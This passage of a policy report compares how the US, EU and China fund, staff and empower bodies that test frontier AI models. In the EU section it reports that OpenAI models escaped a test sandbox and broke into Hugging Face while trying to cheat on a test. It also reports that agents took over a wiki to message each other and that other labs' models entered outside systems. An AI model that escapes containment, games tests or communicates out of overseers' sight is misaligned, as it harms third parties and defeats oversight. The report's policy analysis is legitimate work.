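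Kelly left soon after President Trump took office. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

The work changed less than this language suggested. Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for national security risks, and told CAISI to also assess foreign models and defend American companies against foreign rules. The White House's AI Action Plan then added about 15 more tasks, from studying Chinese models for political bias to revising the government's instructions for responding to cyberattacks. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists these tasks and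 puts the staff available to do them at 20 to 30.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, nevertheless calls CAISI the government's densest concentration of AI talent. Most of its staff are computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning specialists, with experience at frontier AI companies, research universities and startups. The think tank wants Congress to give CAISI more money, so it has a reason to praise the staff. But it is not a natural defender of a body that President Biden created, and neither is Dean Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator but also thought CAISI had hired well.

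### What $10 million a year buys

CAISI's successor receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to the Associated Press report published by ABC News. The America First Policy Institute puts the centre's funding at $30 million in total since 2024 and says it has no regular annual appropriation. The two figures agree if the centre received about $10 million in each of three years. But if the think tank is right about the appropriation, the centre cannot count on getting the money again.

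The centre's allocation is tiny by the industry's standards. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days, so the whole allocation would cover the AI use of about 17 such researchers, with nothing left for salaries. The real costs are probably lower on both sides, because OpenAI does not pay its own list prices and developers may let government testers use their models free of charge. But the centre also has to run expensive tests, so the America First Policy Institute thinks it can employ fewer people for its budget than most agencies can.

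The think tank proposes $50 million to $100 million a year. By the same calculation, that would cover the AI use of 83 to 167 OpenAI researchers. The centre would still be a small agency, but it could run tests at roughly the scale at which the companies work.

The other obstacle the America First Policy Institute identifies is pay. In 2025 the maximum salary on the ordinary federal pay scale was $195,200, while the median software engineer at an AI company earned more than $500,000. Recruits also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. These conditions deter applicants, but the British institute has almost the same pay limit, about $195,000 for staff below its senior leadership, and employs at least three times as many people. Low pay therefore cannot be the main reason the American centre is so small. Britain gave its institute a much larger budget, and the prime minister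 supported it in its first months.

### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he lasted only four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House asked Burns to resign after realising that he had worked at Anthropic. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and had "decided to move in a different direction".

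Anthropic was in a dispute with the government at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the department's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The administration reportedly would not accept a former Anthropic employee, even though the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, was reportedly using Mythos, the company's most powerful model.

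It is reasonable to want to keep recent Anthropic staff away from testing Anthropic's models, but a government can manage the conflict of interest by making them sell their shares and sit out certain decisions, much as Ian Hogarth sold his stake when he joined the British taskforce. Excluding them altogether makes hiring harder, because only a few companies employ people who have worked on frontier models. A government that rejects candidates from any company it has quarrelled with will soon run out of people with that experience.

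Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns. He had then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. His background in managing science and defence research was a reasonable qualification for leading a standards body, though he had less direct experience of frontier AI than Burns.

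### Executive Order 14409

While CAISI was changing directors, the White House was deciding who should test the most dangerous models. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours before, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. He signed a reduced version in private on 2 June. This account comes from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

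The text of Executive Order 14409 appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks, meaning secret standard tests, of how capable an AI model is in cyber operations such as hacking.
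2. They set a threshold on those tests. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
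5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The developer can decline at every stage. The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence or advance approval for releasing a model. The government can have at most 30 days, so a developer that offered two days would still comply. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

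The process covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. CAISI was already responsible for testing for chemical and biological dangers, yet the order never mentions CAISI. The order gives the commerce secretary a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might not take part in this arrangement, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order came with no new money. The agencies also had to set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse for information on software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for one in its next budget.

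CISA was short of people too. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, had left or lost their jobs since Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). The agency's acting director planned to hire about 300 people. The NSA is much better placed. Even Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who defended CAISI that summer, called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise world-class.

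### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Because the tests are secret, nobody outside this small group of agencies has the information to catch a mistake. The federation, a science policy nonprofit, also objects that the order gives no criteria for trusted partners, so a bank or power company has no way of knowing why it did not get early access to a model that could find flaws in its systems.

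The federation wants research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The federation accepts that another layer of review would take time and money.

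This proposal is practical because it keeps the tests secret without leaving them entirely to the people who wrote them. However, the assessors would be independent mostly from industry. The Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. They would probably catch technical errors, but they might be slower to tell the department that it had set the threshold too high or chosen the wrong partners.

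### The halt to public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the order was being put into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could continue testing and sharing its findings with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

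A government has good reasons to keep some results secret. Publishing them could help criminals, and a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass. But the instruction covered CAISI's public reports in general, including its research on weaknesses in Chinese models, in which it had warned American businesses against using them.

That research was one reason for Budd's objection. In a letter on 30 June, the Republican senator asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces the letter. Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and model developers, and that the NSA and CAISI could work together. He supported the president's aims for AI, and he did not object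 to the executive order or ask for compulsory testing.

The reason the officials gave would have justified a pause of about two months, because the order's deadline for the new tests was 1 August. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing.

The administration showed in June that it could act forcefully against an AI company without a new law. It made Anthropic disable its newest and most powerful models, citing what the company called unspecified national security concerns, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) refers to a letter imposing export controls, and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5.

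The American government could not require tests of frontier AI models, but it could use export law to make a model unavailable. Export law is an imprecise tool, and it works badly without trusted testing to support it. The company and its customers had no published finding to dispute and no fault they could see repaired.

CAISI had little visible part in these decisions. Axios reported that Lutnick discussed wider access to advanced models at a summit of the G7 group of rich democracies, while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also had influence over the subject, although he did not directly oversee AI testing.

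On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always going to be temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). In April, however, the department had presented him simply as "the next Director". The department said in July that it expected to name a successor within weeks, but the post was still empty in November.

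### A framework nobody outside can read

On 3 August, weeks after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test, the White House announced that the voluntary framework was finished. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that an official said the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing what to do next. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, the White House did not publish the document, describe the measures it would use or say when companies would start using them.

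Meeting a 60-day deadline would be a good result compared with the government's record on earlier AI duties. Lawrence and colleagues could search public documents to check whether those duties had been met, but outsiders have only an unnamed official's word that the August framework is complete, and they cannot judge its quality.

The secret tests should probably stay secret, but publishing the start date, the list of participating companies and the number of models tested would help a hacker very little. Without this information, Congress can't tell whether the voluntary scheme covers every frontier developer or only those that find it convenient.

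The framework's weaknesses also became a problem for Britain. While the White House was asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers that autumn, any delay in the American review would also have delayed the British one.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his term for AI of any kind, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies voluntarily committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). They also promised protections against AI getting into systems where it should not be (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

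Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms similarly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Sunak had objected in 2023 to companies assessing themselves. The Accord provides for outside assessors, but each company hires its own.

The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Meanwhile, Trump put four officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. They include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the body has no statutory authority.

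The Force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Accord gives the Force no penalty to back up that warning. Companies may take it seriously anyway after what happened to Anthropic in June, but a rule they can read in advance would be much better than fear of an unpredictable government.

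The Force set its first firm deadlines on 3 December, when it met representatives of the six companies. By 31 December each company must hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. Companies that miss this deadline face no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

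The dates are an improvement on a promise with no timetable, and anyone will be able to see in January which companies have named an auditor. But the order of the deadlines is odd, because companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. They will also have very few auditors to choose from, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators at work by the autumn, so they may need to change little.

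In November the administration had still not said how it would monitor the Accord. CAISI would have been an obvious candidate, since its staff already tested the companies' models. By then it had been renamed CAISSI, but it had no permanent director.

### The request to report to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials were asked in the autumn to report informally to a White House office. The centre officially remained part of the Commerce Department. The two spoke anonymously to protect staff still at the centre. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

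Critics fear that the arrangement will let politics influence decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public's interest. The centre has no law establishing it and no permanent director, so it has little protection if a presidential aide dislikes a result.

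Others think an office that reports to the president's staff might get more attention, and perhaps more money, than a small one several layers down in the Commerce Department. The British experience gives this view some support. Hogarth's taskforce recruited quickly while he reported to the prime minister, and AISI kept working after its move to the Cabinet Office.

Being close to the head of government does not by itself make a testing body less honest. Britain announced AISI's move, and the institute went on publishing research. Critics of the American case worry that CAISI's staff report to the White House informally. Nobody has published the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the president's aides receive finished findings or help to write them.

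If the optimistic reading is right and the White House wants a stronger centre, we would expect it to appoint a director, ask Congress for a larger budget and let the staff publish what is safe to publish. By early November it had not filled the post or lifted the halt on reports, and the allocation was still $10 million. The request was recent, though, and a budget takes more than a few weeks to change.

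### Incapacity, choice or transfer

The centre's small budget and staff explain some of its difficulties. A centre of 20 to 30 people cannot test every important model for every danger while also writing standards and advising other agencies. But the government had hired good people within the limits of federal pay, and most of the centre's other difficulties did not come from a lack of skill. Officials dismissed Burns, told CAISI to stop publishing, and left the director's post vacant, and a larger staff would not have prevented any of these decisions.

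The evidence for a move to the security agencies is stronger. The executive order gave the NSA the decisive role in cyber testing. Days later, a presidential memorandum directed defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing advanced AI, including through joint testing. The Super Intelligence Force is under the director of national intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the June directives as part of a shift in a policy that was still unclear. On this view, the government still wanted testing, but in secret and by people who already handle classified information.

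Authority has certainly moved, but it is much harder to tell whether capacity moved with it, because the NSA does not publish how many people it has assigned to AI testing and the order supplied no new money. CISA, which is supposed to help, has been shrinking. It is also not obvious who will take over the parts of CAISI's work that are not about hacking.

Political choices, including the transfer to the security agencies, therefore explain more than incapacity does. The administration wanted early warning of dangerous hacking abilities without regulating developers. Its order is a reasonable way to achieve that limited aim, but a poor way to tell the public whether AI companies' products are safe. For cars, the government does this through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests vehicles, shares the data and sets national standards.

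Groups that disagree about the centre's purpose agree on many of its problems. The America First Policy Institute says it has too little money, too few staff and no authorisation from Congress. OpenAI's June proposals to Congress made similar points. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, says the administration's "gutting of agencies" has undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. The Federation of American Scientists focuses on the NSA, but it too wants NIST to have a larger role and more of the rules to be published.

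They also both fear political interference, because the centre exists at the discretion of whichever administration is in power. The America First Policy Institute wants a law partly to stop a future Democratic president from giving the centre work on diversity and discrimination, while the critics quoted by the Associated Press worry about what the present White House might do to the centre's findings.

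Their remedies differ most over the centre's relationship with industry. The America First Policy Institute wants the centre to be a "front door" where companies can ask the government for help, including deregulation. Under its proposal, the centre would also help American firms beat foreign competitors and evaluate those firms' models for national security risks. Staff who promote a company's interests may find it awkward to report a serious fault in its model. The federation's proposal avoids this conflict by using assessors who take no money from developers.

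The House bill would put the centre into law, making it harder for a president to abolish. Funding of $50 million to $100 million a year would let it hire more testers. But a president could still leave it without a director and keep its reports secret, unless Congress also required the government to fill the post and publish what it safely could.

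## How the European Union and China use legal powers over AI models

The European Union and China made binding rules for AI before their officials had learned how to apply them. Britain and the United States staffed testing institutes but gave them no power to compel AI companies to do anything.

Legal powers can make up for some missing expertise. A regulator that can order a company to explain how it built a model does not have to work this out by experiment, as British researchers do. It can also make companies do and pay for most of the testing. But the regulator still needs staff who can tell when an explanation is wrong or a test is too easy.

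### What the AI Office may do

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. Every developer has to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The Act adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model above its computing threshold poses one. Developers of these models must assess and reduce large-scale dangers, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons, and must report serious incidents.

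For the first year the AI Office could only encourage companies to comply. It worked mainly through what The EU AI Act Newsletter calls technical compliance dialogues, and through a code of practice that shows developers one way to meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how these powers build on each other. A case would run roughly like this:

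1. The AI Office requests documents, such as a model's technical description or the results of the developer's own safety tests.
2. If the documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this when its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside specialists, issues a formal alert about a systemic risk. The developer must give access to the model and, if asked, to its source code.
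3. If the AI Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to comply or to add safeguards. In an extreme case it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
4. The developer can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these binding and take no further action, as it often does in competition cases.
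5. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first show the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 3 per cent fine would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine a company that refuses access or supplies incomplete information. It imposes these fines directly, which avoids the weakness of the EU's data protection law, which relies on national authorities, some of them short of staff.

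However, the Act does not require developers to get approval or wait for official testing before releasing a model in Europe. The AI Office can examine a model if it has concerns about it.

### What the staff figures count

In June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The best-known figure for the office's staff, 36, covers only the unit that evaluates models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Virkkunen and Stan were apparently describing the same unit, so a few people may have left in the meantime, or one count may have included temporary staff.

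The European Commission lists six units in the AI Office, and several of them promote AI in fields such as robotics and health. Two units, one for safety and one for regulation and compliance, do most of the enforcement of the rules for AI models. They had 71 people between them at the end of July and expected about 40 more posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

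How far the Commission is from the 160 staff demanded by 2030 depends on which staff are counted. Pour Demain, a European think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models, as Christoph reports. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) compares that number with the current 36, which implies that the team should more than quadruple. But supervising models also takes lawyers, many of whom work in the compliance unit. If the 160 includes them, the starting point is closer to 71, and the posts planned for 2027 would bring the total to about 111, more than two-thirds of the target. The gap is probably somewhere in between, since the compliance unit also handles other parts of the Act. An earlier appeal in European Business Review asked for more than 200 people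 in the same two units.

By any of these counts, the AI Office has fewer specialists than it needs, and it competes with other governments for them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* noted that Britain's AISI started with more than twice the AI Office's budget of €46.5 million, and that at least two people had left Brussels for AISI in 2025. London offered researchers who wanted to test frontier models in public service fewer procedures and a hundred colleagues doing the same work.

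The Commission can fill part of the gap with outside experts and help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Its Scientific Panel advises on how to evaluate models and which ones pose a systemic risk. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. These experts can help judge difficult questions, but panel members have other jobs and cannot read every developer's paperwork.

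A 2026 amendment to the Act also added to the AI Office's workload by making it the supervisor of AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, until December 2027. The EU has therefore moved faster on frontier models than on the software employers already use, which is similar to what trade unions complained about at the time of the Bletchley summit.

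### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first big test of these powers came before they took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a closed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Stan, the models were trying to cheat on OpenAI's test. Anthropic reported the same month that its own models had got into three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems. In September Google said that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies.

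Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Americans had also relied on voluntary disclosure, since no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Members of both parties in Congress responded with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow down a dangerous model, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026).

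The EU had a reporting rule, but two other cases showed its limits. In May, OpenAI's models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission later admitted that OpenAI had not filed the report the Act required. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts over two months and passed messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and then filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

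The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the wiki case fits neither category well, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. Yet a regulator would want to hear quickly about agents using an abandoned website to communicate in a way nobody intended.

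Outside researchers discovered what was happening on the wiki, while OpenAI and the AI Office both missed it. A duty to report does not help if the company has not noticed anything. Doubling the AI Office's staff would not have solved this either, unless some of them could have watched what the agents were doing inside the company. By early August, the AI Office had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI developers, which might reveal some cases that a company has noticed but kept quiet about.

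### From questions to investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties.

The Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, and a spokesman said most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). This may overstate the amount of safety work. Nemko, a testing and certification company, says the figure refers to a separate set of requests about copyright, including the required summaries of training material. Few companies build the most advanced models, so most of the 30 were plausibly asked about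 their training data but not about their defences against a model escaping.

Virkkunen said in October that the safety questions went to developers of the most advanced models. They covered testing by outsiders, monitoring of how customers use models, and security, including whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of. These are sensible questions, and the last concerns a problem close to what went wrong in July.

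OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covered such escapes.

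Britain's institute could have asked the same questions, but it could not have required the companies to answer. The companies knew that they might be fined 3 per cent of their turnover if their replies to the AI Office were incomplete. The episode is also some evidence of the AI Office's expertise, because officials had to understand the first set of documents well enough to see what was missing.

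In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Officials wanted to know more about the break-ins and whether any of the victims were in the EU. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Nearly five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the case was still at the first of the five steps.

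The rest could take years, judging by a closely related law. Under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At that pace, a fine for the Hugging Face break-in would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved will be several generations out of date. Bremmer and Suleyman predicted that AI law in general would lag behind the technology in much this way, and they look right on this point.

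An investigation can change how companies behave long before it ends in a fine. Christoph argues that online platforms began to take the Digital Services Act seriously once they saw the Commission asking detailed questions and publishing its preliminary findings. A developer could also settle early by offering binding commitments, for instance to disconnect its test environments from the internet. Such commitments would probably do more for safety than a fine two years later, provided the AI Office had staff who could check that the company kept them.

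Some critics want the Commission to move faster. Risto Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. He called information requests "a necessary first step" but said they were not enough to enforce the Act, Soares reports. In October his newsletter described growing criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Benifei thinks the AI Office has all the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and technical expertise.

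### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Benifei may be too confident about the legal powers. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market. Lawmakers included this exemption to avoid burdening scientists. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it had never released.

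Several lawyers therefore doubt that the AI Office can punish anyone for the incident. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on sale. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. Some of the Act's wording supports this view. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, and it may learn this during training, so at least one duty can begin before release.

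The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI was running a laboratory test, but the model got out and broke into a real company. A court could reasonably decide that this accident did not turn the laboratory test into a real-world one.

The Commission has a more promising argument that does not depend on the status of the escaped model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in Europe and have signed the code of practice, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. If a company fails to contain one model, the AI Office can fairly ask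 whether the same containment is good enough for the models it is preparing to sell. However, this argument would punish the company for its general procedures, when the damage came from a model that the Act may not cover.

Even if the AI Office won the argument, its remedies would be awkward to apply. It could not recall a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could also claim to have fixed the problem, or to have shut down one model and moved to another. He wants regulators to specify which precautions they can demand, such as keeping models off the internet until the developer has dealt with the safety problem.

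This dispute is about the wording of the law, so more experts would not resolve it. It concerns the period before release, when frontier models are most likely to behave in ways their developers did not expect and when companies increasingly use them to build the next generation. If the courts side with the companies, the EU will have strong powers over models on sale but very weak powers over models still in the laboratory, and only an amendment to the law could change that.

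### How China tests services before launch

China's rules let officials decide whether a generative AI service can launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules in April 2023. It issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, with six other government bodies in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. The EU took more than four years to go from proposing the AI Act to applying its first duties for general-purpose models. China moved faster partly because its rules were administrative and did not need a legislature's approval.

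The Measures apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots, must pass a security assessment and file its details with the regulator. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The company tests its service against a technical standard, or hires another organisation to do so.
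2. It sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration's provincial office, with information about its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Officials review the documents and put their own questions to the model.
4. The provincial office passes the application to the national regulator, which makes the final decision. The regulator periodically publishes a list of the services that have passed.

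In practice this procedure works much like a licence, although the Chinese word for it means "filing", which suggests that the company simply informs the government. The company cannot properly open the service to the public until the regulator has accepted the filing. Once they had approval, Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to everyone at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the Measures took effect.

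China's cybersecurity standards committee issued the detailed standard in February 2024, and a national standard with the same purpose took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. A company had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, draw at least 1,000 of them, and show that at least 90 per cent of the answers were acceptable.

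The standard also required companies to test which questions a model refuses to answer. A company needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Because of the second limit, a company could not pass with a chatbot that refused to discuss anything about China.

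Chinese officials test the models as well as checking the paperwork. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that they were testing models from startups and from large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, and that many of the questions were about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company in Hangzhou said a team of officials had worked from its conference room. The company failed the first time without learning exactly why, adjusted its model and passed on the second attempt, after months of work.

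By the end of 2024 the national regulator had accepted filings for 302 services, 238 of them during that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has continued to grow. One company may have several services in the total. The total excludes many products built on another company's approved model, which need only a simpler registration with a provincial office. Provincial offices had registered 105 such products by the end of 2024.

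### Controlling content and assessing severe risks

Those numbers are good evidence that China can control what AI services tell the public. Hundreds of services have gone through a mandatory test, and the regulator can order changes or stop a service from launching. China already had a large internet censorship system, with officials who knew which subjects were sensitive and companies that employed people to filter them. Adapting that system to chatbots took much less new expertise than building a laboratory to test for biological weapons would have.

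The two tasks need very different pass marks. If one answer in ten is politically awkward, the regulator can tell the company to block a few more keywords, but a model that gave useful help with a nerve agent that often would be extremely dangerous. Testing for such help requires chemists who can judge the answers and several days of determined attempts to get around the safeguards. A sample of 1,000 standard questions would be very unlikely to be enough.

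The 2024 standard told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it set no tests or pass marks for these dangers, so a company could meet every numerical requirement without finding out whether its model could help with an attack.

Some Chinese researchers do study severe risks. In February 2025 several leading institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's nearest equivalent to the British and American institutes. The association is a network of existing research bodies with no regulatory powers. That July the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published results from tests of Chinese and foreign models for risks including hacking, deception, self-replication, and biological and chemical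 weapons. No model crossed the researchers' "red line" for intolerable risk, but the researchers could not rule out that most had passed an earlier warning line for biological and chemical risks.

This shows that China has people able to do much the same kind of work as AISI, but not that the Cyberspace Administration uses their results when it decides on a filing. The published standard did not require it to. The Shanghai tests are also more than a year old, and models have become far more capable since.

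The most recent evidence comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference. Its contributors come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, and from foreign universities and safety groups. The report examined public information on 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying that companies comply. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

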